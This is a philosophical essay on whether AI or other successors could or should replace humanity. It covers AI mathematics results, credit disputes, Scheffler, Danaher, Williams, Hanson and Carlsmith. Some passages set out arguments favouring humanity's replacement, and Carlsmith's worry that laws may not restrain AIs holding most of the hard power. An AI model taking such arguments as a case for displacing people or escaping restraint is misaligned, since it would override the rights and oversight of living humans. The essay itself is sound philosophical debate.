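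OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing an internal version of its Astra model needed to solve the ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices, or about $200 a problem. Suppose a mathematician who costs $100,000 a year solves one such problem in that time. The same money would buy 500 solutions from the model, so if these were the only two options, the human solution would have to be worth more than 500 of the model's to justify the expense. This comparison is crude, because it leaves out the cost of training the model and assumes that suitable problems won't run out, but it shows how low a threshold of 2 may turn out to be.

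Kakaes reports in the weekly newsletter *Transformation* that mathematicians at OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous AI agents to find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This would resolve one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the result.

These results have led to arguments about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* discusses Astra's work on the soficity problem, which asks whether every group can be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. The key step in the work combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI seemed to ignore both papers in its first press release. The mathematician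 Fournier-Facio says the papers showed that people had not reached a stalemate on the problem, though he accepts that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in their paper.

A similar dispute arose in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

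People in these disputes can want proper credit without believing that human authorship makes a theorem or an enzyme more valuable. Credit affects careers, and it is dishonest to take it for someone else's ideas. But the disputes do show that it can be hard to say whether a work is by humans or their successors. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, raised this problem about First Proof, a challenge in February that gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions. She asked how we judge how much of the work is human once people are involved.

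Joint work might help the teacher. Willison (2026) quotes an account of what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines work together, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical grunt work. Suppose that in the shared future each of the 950 works is one-tenth human, and that human work counts *w* times as much as machine work. The total is then 950 × (0.9 + 0.1*w*), which exceeds 1,000 once *w* is above about 1.53. A fairly modest preference for human work would be enough to keep people involved, provided that they really contributed a tenth and didn't become superfluous, as the grandmasters who teamed up with chess engines did.

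### Being first and understanding

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. He pointed to the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s with a huge computer calculation. He thought people had little doubt that the theorem was true but were unhappy because they also wanted to understand a proof of it.

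Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. He believed it still had interesting questions, but his papers had given others his results without conveying enough of how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and helping others use them.

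Thurston was human, but his early work on foliations still led other mathematicians to leave the field. A successor could do the same to all of mathematics, or it could share its ideas as generously as Thurston later did. If human understanding is what counts, how generously an achiever shares its ideas may matter more than whether it is human.

If a theorem has value only when people understand it, a future with only successors scores zero, as it did when works needed a conscious audience and successors were unconscious. The shared future then beats humans alone if people understand more than 50 of the successors' 900 works. That may be harder than it sounds. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's warning that results may start to arrive faster than anyone can review and process them. He thinks mathematicians would still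 have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for.

Thurston wrote about human understanding when all mathematicians were human. If nonhuman successors understand their theorems at least as well as we understand ours, someone who follows Thurston still has to explain why the successors' understanding shouldn't count.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers whether it matters who discovers something first. He grew up admiring explorers and scientists. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated when he found that Roald Amundsen had reached the South Pole a month before him. Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. Similarly, if machines discover everything worth discovering, people can no longer lead lives of discovery.

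Lederman once found this a strong reason for dread, but he no longer thinks being first is what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

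Penicillin is a convenient example for Lederman because its usefulness far exceeds any value there might be in discovering it. Srinivasa Ramanujan is a better test. As a young man in India, he worked out for himself a number of results that European mathematicians already knew. The world gained little from his rediscovering them, but they still seem remarkable achievements. That supports Lederman's claim about priority. It also suggests that discovering something for oneself has some value that reading it in a book doesn't, and people could still have that value after successors had proved everything first.

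Lederman thinks that some truths, including mathematical ones, may be good to understand no matter who discovered them. He also thinks a world where machines did all the necessary work could be much better than ours. But this doesn't console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He compares his feelings with those of his in-laws' neighbours in an Italian valley where the dialects are dying out. The dialects have different words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts, but young people now buy their chestnuts in a shop. The older people regret this, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

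Not every such loss causes grief. William Shanks published 707 digits of pi in 1873, nearly 200 of them wrong. He also spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't miss calculation by hand. Future mathematicians might feel the same about us, and be puzzled that anyone wanted to spend ten years looking for a proof.

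He is more afraid of no longer being able to follow what is going on. He doesn't consider himself a star of philosophy and can't understand every detail of what the stars of other fields do, but he understands enough to feel part of a common effort to advance knowledge. The teacher has felt this too, although she never proved anything new. She would lose that feeling if successors' mathematics became as incomprehensible to people as ours is to a cockroach, even if there were still 50 human works to admire.

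## Whether human projects need human successors

The teacher feels part of a common effort that began long before her and that she assumes will go on long after her. If her work matters partly because other people will carry mathematics on, then a future without people makes her work matter less now, and a count of great works leaves out that loss.

### The asteroid and the last generation

Most of us take it for granted that other people will go on living after we die. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, calls this continuation of human life the *afterlife* and argues that we depend on it more than we notice. In his *doomsday scenario*, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, and many would also lose interest in what they were doing. Few would be indifferent because they won't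 be there to see it, and few would try to weigh the end of all joy against the end of all suffering.

Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may take longer to find than humanity has left, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Campaigns for social reform and efforts to keep a tradition going have the same weakness. Scheffler is less sure about novels and theoretical physics, which have no practical goal but usually aim at an audience.

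People unsurprisingly give up on goals they can't reach. Samuel Scheffler is more surprised that they happily pursue goals that only others will live to see achieved. A researcher who expects to die before anyone finds a cure still works on it, but she might stop if she learned that everyone else would die soon after her. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

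The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which could explain much of the dismay. Scheffler's second case, the *infertility scenario*, avoids this problem because nobody has to die early. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. The case resembles the peaceful decline, except that nobody chose it and no successors are coming. James describes an apathy that spreads even to music, food and sex. Scheffler doesn't commit himself to these details, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

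One objection is that these people would be worried about themselves, since the youngest would grow old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that even if robots could do the nursing, the end of humanity would still seem a catastrophe. He does allow exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain and would probably still value their friends, and games like Monopoly would be no more pointless than before. If successors turned human mathematics into something like a game, as Hurka's view suggests they might, people who knew humanity was ending could therefore stay more interested in it than they would in serious mathematics. But Scheffler suspects that we enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, and people who had lost those things might not want the rest.

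The conjecture is about attitudes, which can be mistaken. Suppose a drug could make the last generation believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. Before taking it, they would not think it would make their work valuable again. Scheffler infers that we take the value of our activities to depend on whether people will actually live after us, not just on our believing they will. He grants that we might be wrong about this. He doesn't think we would be wrong about cancer research, but he is unsure about a historian who lost faith in his planned study of Bulgarian military history.

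### Whether we should get over it

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks the historian should carry on. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures, describes her disagreement with Scheffler over Alvy Singer, a boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Alvy won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. Wolf thinks that even then there would be time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She accepts that the news would be unsettling at first, but sees no good reason for us not to eventually "snap out of it".

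Her reply works best for activities that achieve their purpose within a lifetime. The teacher could still delight a pupil by showing why there are infinitely many primes. Her reply works less well for someone who has spent thirty years on the first third of a dictionary. That person might snap out of it by finding something else to do, but the dictionary would remain unfinished.

Harry Frankfurt doubts that the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler suggests. According to the same review, he thinks it may reflect little more than the fact that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". Scheffler's lectures contain a partial answer, which is that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that the love isn't real. The wish for humanity to continue may be just as real. But Frankfurt's explanation does weaken the wish as evidence that our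 work depends on later people, because evolution might have made us dread the end of humanity even if it didn't.

### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) quotes Bennett's 1978 remark that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because it has been an exciting story and some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Bennett thought this was only his personal preference, so he had no argument for people who didn't share it, and Knutzen tries to find one.

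Knutzen suggests that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent valuable cultural developments. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 years and have had quantum mechanics for about 100. It would be strange if we had already discovered most of what we could. He contrasts this view with Scheffler's emphasis on preserving what we value, which would allow each generation to be content if culture never changed again. On the unfinished business view, progress itself makes continuing worthwhile.

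The reasons to continue can't all be moral. Feeding everybody may be more urgent than launching another space probe. But as Knutzen points out, the need to feed people gives us no reason to make sure there are people, while the search for intelligent life on other planets might. (If there were no people, nobody would be hungry.) So the main reasons have to come from goods like knowledge, and Knutzen's chief example is science.

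This makes the argument a poor defence against successors, because they would be good at science. If what matters is that somebody finishes the business, we should hand it to whoever will finish it soonest. Even without successors, the argument gives humanity a reason to continue only while there is business left. It doesn't help to reply that the story Bennett enjoyed is about us. A reader who has followed a family through a long novel wants to know what becomes of them, and would feel cheated if the last chapter were about a cleverer family, but that wish would be just as strong if the characters had no business to finish.

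### What we might owe the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity die out, the dead would have a complaint. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

In a later exchange, Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future* (2022) states the principle behind this. Suppose someone does more than duty requires, at great sacrifice to herself, because she reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. If they then fail to promote that good, they wrong her. Her judgment must be reasonable because people have also died for causes that we would be right to abandon.

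They were replying to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose article *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) makes two main criticisms. The first is that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. Suppose a farmer ruined her back clearing a stony field for her descendants, and ten generations have eaten from it. They may have done all she could ask, or the tenth may also have to produce an eleventh. The second criticism is that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people benefit from coming into existence. If they don't, an eleventh generation would not increase the good the farmer did for anybody.

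Even if we owe the dead something, successors might be able to meet part of that obligation. Imagine an astronomer who lost her sight compiling a star catalogue, hoping that later observers would use it to work out how stars move. A successor who used it that way would do more to make her sacrifice worthwhile than human descendants who left it in a cellar. But the farmer wanted her own descendants to eat, and successors can't fulfil that wish.

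### Sooner or later

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal perspective, it doesn't matter exactly when. He thinks the wish to preserve our species is reasonable, but for local and personal reasons. People want successors who will think about them and their work after they die, and many have children partly to leave behind something they value. This can be central to an ethical life, though some people take it to pathological lengths. So each generation may have good reason to want another after it, even though an impartial observer would have no reason to prefer more generations to fewer.

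Shiller uses Lenman's argument to support replacement. He finds our attachment to our species understandable, but doesn't think anyone can give a weighty justification for it. People who want successors for the sake of what those successors would achieve can't easily use Lenman's argument. If more great achievements make an outcome better, as the third premise says, then it is better for humanity to last another ten thousand years and keep producing them than to die out next century. It would then matter impersonally when we die out, and the question would be whether successors would use the time better.

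The total amount of happiness or achievement may still be the wrong reason to care when humanity goes extinct. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, raises a problem for the utilitarian view that we should postpone extinction to increase the sum of happiness. Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, although the dystopia might contain more happiness in total. The same problem arises if we add up great works instead. A tyranny that forced its composers to work for ten thousand years might produce more masterpieces than a short free age, but few people would be sorry if it ended early.

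Lenman's personal reasons don't require the successors to be human. An author who hopes to be read in two hundred years wants a reader who understands her, and a nonhuman successor might understand her better than her great-grandchildren would.

### Artificial heirs

In a footnote, Scheffler asks us to imagine that human beings were about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons was about to emerge. If their arrival would restore our confidence in what we do, perhaps we need future persons, not humans in particular. Or perhaps we need beings who share our values, in which case humans who didn't share them wouldn't help. He suspects the new species might console us, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but wouldn't seem as good as the survival of our own.

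Part of his reason is that the future would feel less like home. Because we expect friends, relatives and compatriots to outlive us, we can think of the future as "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. He doubts that nonhuman persons could give us that feeling. But if people brought up these successors or worked beside them for decades, the last humans might know them quite well.

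John Danaher and Nyholm worry that automation will leave workers with less chance to achieve anything, but Danaher is more hopeful about successors. His *Why we should create artificial offspring* starts from Scheffler's idea that the "afterlife", meaning the lives that follow ours, is an important source of meaning in our own. Danaher argues that we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure whatever gives our lives meaning. He claims that artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure the right kind of afterlife, so we have reason to create them. He doesn't say that this reason outweighs all others, or that people should stop having children. His argument rests on the meaning that creating artificial offspring would add to our lives now, not on how good the offspring's lives would be for them.

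Only some machines would qualify as successors. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds a daughter called Lal. The offspring would have to perceive the world and act in it much as we do, share enough of our values, care about similar projects, and be willing to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and traditions. Personal relationships with the people who made them would help but might not be necessary. He adds in a footnote that their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly above it, because otherwise they might stop caring about our projects.

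Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be better heirs than human children. They could be tireless and less easily distracted, and they could leave the solar system before the sun destroys the Earth, since they would need neither air nor water. Creating them also wouldn't require any woman to go through pregnancy.

He gives two arguments that our successors need not be human. The first is that in the infertility scenario we despair over the loss of future strangers, so our concern can't depend on a biological connection with our own families. He infers that it depends on a similar way of life, and that species doesn't matter. But the strangers in James's novel would all have been human, so the case shows that we care about more than our relatives but leaves open how far our concern extends beyond our species.

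The second argument repeats the doomsday scenario. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after you die. Danaher expects this to cause as much despair as the original case. Perhaps it would, but we might feel terrible about the destruction of any beings we had grown fond of. The asteroid in the original case would also horrify us partly because it killed our friends.

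A better test would be to add successors to the infertile world who were willing to take over every laboratory, choir and library. If people recovered all their old enthusiasm, Danaher would be right. I expect the answer to vary with the project. Cancer researchers could be confident that someone would find the cure, but once the last human had died it would help nobody, unless the successors also got cancer. A number theorist might hardly be affected.

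The advantage of lasting longer depends on how much we need the future. Danaher mentions Mark Johnston's objection that Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next to make its life valuable and the last has nobody to rely on. Suppose that half the value of each generation's projects is secure and the other half depends on how well the next generation does. If a life whose projects lose nothing has a value of 1, the last generation gets 0.5, the one before it 0.75 and the one before that 0.875. Ten generations before the end, the loss is about 0.05 per cent. Everyone ends up with nothing only if all the value depends on the next generation. If the dependence is partial, as Scheffler's exceptions suggest, then Alvy's homework is still worth doing, and heirs who will last a billion years add hardly more value to our projects than heirs who will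 last a thousand.

Danaher's limit on ability matters more for the five premises. People who want successors because of what they would achieve want them to far surpass us, but the further successors surpass us, the less likely they are to find our projects worth continuing. We admire our distant ancestors' stone tools, for example, but few of us spend our lives trying to improve them.

### A proof, a religion, a language and a family

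To continue a project, someone has to adopt its aims, start where earlier people left off and accept its standards, even if they later improve those standards. Knowing all about the project isn't enough. A historian of alchemy may understand the subject better than most alchemists did, but she isn't continuing their project, because she isn't trying to make gold.

Mathematics passes this test most easily. In 1967 Robert Langlands wrote a letter proposing deep connections between number theory and the study of symmetry, and mathematicians have worked on the programme ever since. A successor that took up the open conjectures and built on the existing proofs would be continuing the programme in the same sense as a new graduate student. But a successor might instead prove the conjectures in passing while working on something that interested it more, which would complete the programme without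 continuing it. If the aim was for people to understand these connections, as Thurston might have said, the successor would have solved the problems without achieving that aim.

Whether a successor could continue a religion depends partly on what the religion teaches. Buddhists who hold that any sentient being can seek liberation might accept a conscious successor as a fellow follower. Christians who believe that God became human to save human beings would have to decide whether a machine could be baptised. A successor that recited every prayer without believing any of it would only be preserving the liturgy. Some believers may need no heirs. The review of Scheffler's book points out that much biblical teaching urges compassion and help for those in distress while assuming that human life may end soon. Someone who feeds the hungry because God commands it has the same reason to do so in the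 last generation as in any other.

Languages have often passed to new speakers. Most English speakers have few ancestors who spoke it a thousand years ago, and Hebrew returned to everyday use after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and study. If successors argued, joked and brought up their young in Welsh, it would be hard to deny that Welsh was still alive. But they might communicate with one another in faster ways and keep Welsh only for reading old books, in which case they would be studying it as scholars study Sumerian. Even a language they spoke could lose some of its vocabulary, since beings who never ate would have little use for the chestnut words of Lederman's Italian valley.

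A family line is the hardest of the four for successors to continue. No machine can give someone biological descendants, but adoption shows that a family line doesn't have to be genetic. If a couple raised an artificial child who loved them, took their name and told their stories to its own children, they could reasonably say that their family had continued. A successor that a company built after the couple's death would not be family, even if it knew their whole family history.

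Whether successors could continue a project depends on what the people pursuing it are trying to do. *'Humanity'* makes a similar point about our species. Many philosophers seem to build their reasons for valuing humanity into what they mean by the word. Those who value it as a community of inquiry can imagine successors joining it, while those who value it as a family probably can't.

### Continuing our work or making more like it

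Suppose astronomers in James's infertile world detect a civilisation in another galaxy that will produce 1,000 great works and never hear of us. Someone who cares only about the number of great works should be delighted. But the news would not help the woman who has written a third of a dictionary, or a choirmaster who wonders why he should train the last boys to sing Bach. They want someone to continue their own work, and equally good work in another galaxy would not meet that need.

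Successors on Earth could be as unconnected with us as those in the other galaxy. If they ignored our libraries and started from their own questions, they might make 1,000 great works without continuing any of our projects. A less gifted successor that made only 100 might do more for the people who came before it if it finished the dictionary, worked on Langlands's conjectures and kept the choir going.

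In the shared future, successors might take over the projects they could continue better than we could, such as most of mathematics. People would then be left mainly with projects that need human bodies, human families or human believers. Hardly any of these would add to the 50 great works, but they might give the people living then their strongest reason to want human successors.

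## Preferring humans, and what living people are owed

The teacher may want there to be people after her even if she has no project for them to continue. She may simply prefer her own kind, as the father at the school race prefers his own son. Someone without that preference could still object that about eight billion people are already alive, and that nobody may kill them or push them aside to make room for better mathematicians. The preference is a form of partiality, while the objection appeals to individual rights. People who oppose replacement often rely on both, but the two lead to different conclusions about a decline that nobody forces on anyone.

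### Mattering to us

Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, defends the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He first denies that human beings have any importance to the universe, high or low. People long assumed that the cosmos took an interest in them, either because they were splendid or, as Luther thought, because they were badly fallen. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell's laments about how tiny and brief we are rest on the same assumption, since we can fail a test of cosmic significance only if there is one. If the universe has no point of view, human beings can still be important from ours. When we favour them, we need only mean that they are "more important to us".

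Sutton recommends succession from what he calls the point of view of the universe. If Williams is right, there is no such point of view, and Sutton is only telling us what he admires. But the five premises don't depend on it, because someone can hold that pain is bad and proofs are good without believing that the universe has a point of view. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, makes a similar reply to Williams. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers on Williams's behalf that this reply could also support preferring humans. If some reasons to care about things don't depend on what we happen to want, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

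When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism, since "he's one of us" is also what a racist might say. Williams replies that the two differ because racists, when they had to justify themselves, rarely relied on skin colour alone. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped to keep the system going. People don't need a justification of that kind to help other humans. Williams also doubts that our language and technology could justify the preference. If we had to show that human flourishing was simply better than insect flourishing before we used insecticide, we would have trouble, because insects are spectacular too.

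Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history, and that a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuse for it. He seems right that this is possible, and a man who openly said he just liked white people better would be no more admirable than one who justified his racism with lies about skulls. Williams himself admits that the preference for humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

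Williams also replies that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us for a justification or offer us one. By contrast, a man who thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced. Williams's reply may work for cows, but a successor could ask why we preferred a human to it, and would recognize a bad answer.

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* makes a blunter argument, starting from the dispute over AI art. Companies say their programs learn from pictures as human artists do, and artists deny it. The essay says both sides assume that anything sufficiently like a human must be treated like one, and it rejects that assumption. It also warns against basing human worth on a single quality such as intelligence, because anyone who does so will have to give way to a machine that has more of it or deny what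 the machine can plainly do.

The warning is good, but the essay's answer to the comparison with racism is weak. It says that racism and sexism are bad because they diminish the dignity of other humans. This assumes that being human is what matters, which the critic disputes. A racist could likewise say that snobbery is bad because it diminishes the dignity of other white people. The essay avoids this problem when it extends its concern to animals and friendly aliens with the right qualities, but then it no longer defends a preference for humans as such.

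### Which side are you on?

Williams tests the preference by imagining visitors from space. If they simply attack us, he thinks the case is easy, and he quotes the philosopher Max Stirner on fighting off a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." He then imagines visitors who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much pride in one's species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

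Williams compares the resisters to Basques who defend their identity against a larger nation. He says loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We haven't had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

Williams then supposes that the visitors, who know our history well, conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are gone. Collaborators who believe in impartial principles might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

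Grau quotes the reply of Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide that only our removal could prevent much greater misery. But if that really were so, he thought we should reject our tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu was more hesitant. He said self-interest might rationally justify resistance, as it might justify a soldier who deserts when his duty is to die for his country. He also said we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't answer Williams, who was asking whether impartial morality could justify resistance. Self-interest also gives hardly any reason to resist a peaceful decline, which shortens nobody's life.

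Williams may have left out a third kind of person, who resists on principle and feels no special loyalty to the species. She objects that the visitors are about to alter or remove people who haven't agreed to it, and she would object just as strongly if humans did this to the visitors. Williams considers principles we might share with aliens, but he doubts those principles would protect our peculiarities. A principle of consent would protect them, as long as no benefit could justify overriding it. His question is therefore hardest for utilitarians like Singer, for whom consent matters only because of its effects.

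Utilitarians often describe the right standpoint as that of an ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams says that anyone who took on that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on all the happiness too. Grau suspects that no amount of happiness would console a sane being in that position. Whoever is right, Williams's argument doesn't carry over to achievement. Someone who could take in every great theorem and symphony at once might enjoy it, so we can't dismiss the impartial lover of mathematics by saying that her standpoint is unbearable.

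### Whether AIs would be our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that we may favour our own, but he thinks that this will include AIs. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he says that future AIs of human ability will be "literally our descendants". He counts as your "genes" whatever in you shapes your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, and he says that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they help to build. We evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, but Hanson considers it a huge evolutionary mistake to turn that fear on AIs, because natural selection favours those who favour their descendants.

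What natural selection favours is a poor guide to what we should want. If it were a good guide, men would be wrong to spend a free afternoon on anything but donating sperm. Hanson also uses "genes" so broadly that it takes very little to count as a descendant. A pupil who picks up a teacher's sense of humour and love of proof would count as her descendant, yet few parents would trade their own child for the most promising pupil in the class.

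Hanson offers an analogy with people who refuse to let anyone leave Earth because space dwellers might one day dominate. He thinks it is too early to take sides, since there are no space dwellers yet and they would be our descendants too. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than others. With AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everybody, because we should expect our biological grandchildren to be less suited than AIs to an economy of digital minds. Besides, a grandmother can love both her grandchildren and still be appalled at a plan for one to replace the other. If AIs are also our descendants, that is a reason to prefer a future in which both they and our biological descendants live.

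The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined Hanson's wider complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" out of arbitrary loyalty to their own group. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the complaint depends on two claims: that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect, and that future humans will be less like us. To support the first, Hanson argues that AIs will have to fit into social roles designed for humans, and that laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this argument is too hasty, because a machine can fit into the human economy without having human values, and laws may not restrain beings who hold most of the hard power. He also argues that fear of what is different isn't always bigotry. If Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder people, you have good reason to want to keep him from gaining power.

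Carlsmith finds the second claim more interesting. Human values have changed dramatically over the centuries, and Hanson thinks competition and chance drove this more than reasoning did. If so, our distant human descendants might care about nothing we care about. Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that they would, and points out that someone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to control future humans' values, not a reason to stop worrying about AIs.

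Almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, as creatures devoted to causing as much suffering as possible would be. So the fact that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control our values is not much of a reason to leave future people's values alone. Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks, if they thought it over, would be glad that they didn't control our values. Perhaps Aristotle, after a long enough conversation, would agree that slavery was wrong. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with trying to control what future people will value, and he thinks people who want to control the values of AIs should feel some of the same discomfort.

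Carlsmith's argument is also a problem for the teacher. If she prefers humans because they share her values, she has no reason to prefer the humans of ten thousand years from now unless they still share those values.

### What the preference could rest on

Feeling partial to someone doesn't by itself make it reasonable to favor them. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine that you can save either two people drowning on one side of a pier or one person on the other. You may save the one if he is your brother, but not merely because he belongs to your race. They conclude that reasonable partiality requires an attachment that is valuable in itself, and ask whether being human could provide one.

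Pugh and colleagues compare two fires. In one, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien who thinks and feels as we do. They say you should save the alien, so being human can't matter more than being a person. In the other fire the human is conscious too, and they find it at least plausible that you may choose the human. If that is right, the reason must lie outside the two victims' own qualities, which are equal. They suggest that it lies in the biological and cultural history through which humans, and only humans, developed the abilities that set us apart from other animals.

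The table shows what else might ground the preference and how far each candidate would extend it.

| What the preference rests on | Successors it might include | Humans it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the biological species | Modified humans, while they still belong to it | None |
| Descent by birth | Our remote descendants, however much they had changed | None, if distant cousins count |
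| Descent through culture, as Hanson understands it | AIs that learned from us and passed on what they learned | People whose culture owed nothing to ours |
| A shared history | AIs that had taken part in human life for long enough | None |
| A shared life | Successors who grew up or worked among us | Strangers, and people of the distant future |
| Shared values | Any being who cared about the same things, including an alien | Cruel people, and descendants whose values had changed |

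Biology is the easiest of these to state, but it doesn't seem to be what people care about. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of our neighbours are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Williams meant loyalty to human beings in the everyday sense of the word, which is much older than genetics and would include the silicon neighbours. This answers Savulescu's objection, but it also makes Williams's loyalty a weaker argument for preferring humans to their successors. If silicon neighbours can be human because they have always lived among us, an artificial child raised by a human couple might one day be human too.

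Some philosophers think every version of the preference for humans carries little moral weight. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends *moral individualism*, the view that a being's moral status depends on its own characteristics and not on its group. On this view, a conscious successor with abilities like ours would have at least our moral status. McMahan allows that a special relation between members of a species might justify doing marginally more for fellow humans, but thinks it could hardly matter more than shared race. He also points out, in *The ethics of killing*, that partiality to our own species may weaken our concern for outsiders, much as nationalism does.

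Others give our relation to fellow humans more weight. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, argues that belonging to our species can affect whether it is permissible to kill someone, and that this idea is more plausible than McMahan allows. Qi, in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, defends a "mitigated speciesism", on which we have special obligations to fellow humans but shouldn't always put their interests above the comparable interests of animals.

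Pugh and colleagues think that partiality to humanity gives only weak reasons, which apply once we have done what we owe to persons of every kind. But even a weak reason could matter in deciding whether to keep having children. Unlike the alien in the burning building, who has a strong claim to rescue, a successor that nobody has built yet has no claim on anyone, at least if we wrong nobody by failing to create it. In the running example, the teacher's preference would have to outweigh only the 50 additional great works, and no particular being would have a complaint if it did.

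A preference for humans may be outweighed when enough is at stake. If the more deserving boy in the school race needed the prize money for an operation, the father ought to hope that his own son came second. Similarly, successors' works might include cures for diseases that afflict other successors, and losing those cures would be a stronger reason against preferring humans than losing symphonies.

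### What the fleet may not do

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines a murderous alien fleet that a microbe or a computer virus might defeat, and asks whether we should use one. He bets that even Larry Page would side with humanity. He also thinks it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He appeals to our rights to life, liberty and property, and says that aliens who want to kill us aren't as superior as they think. They might still be better at mathematics, but that wouldn't give them a right to our planet.

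We can distinguish these rights from loyalty by reversing the story. Suppose a human fleet is on its way to kill a peaceful alien people and take their planet. The teacher should hope it succeeds if she opposed the first fleet only out of loyalty to humans, and hope it fails if she opposed that fleet because of the victims' rights. Most people would presumably side with the aliens, which suggests that much of our horror at the original fleet has little to do with loyalty to humans.

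Rights rule out more than killing. If the fleet made everyone infertile by putting something in the water, we might all live to ninety in perfect comfort, but the aliens would have made a decision that was ours to make. The painless improvements that Williams's visitors have in mind would also violate people's liberty, however much good they did.

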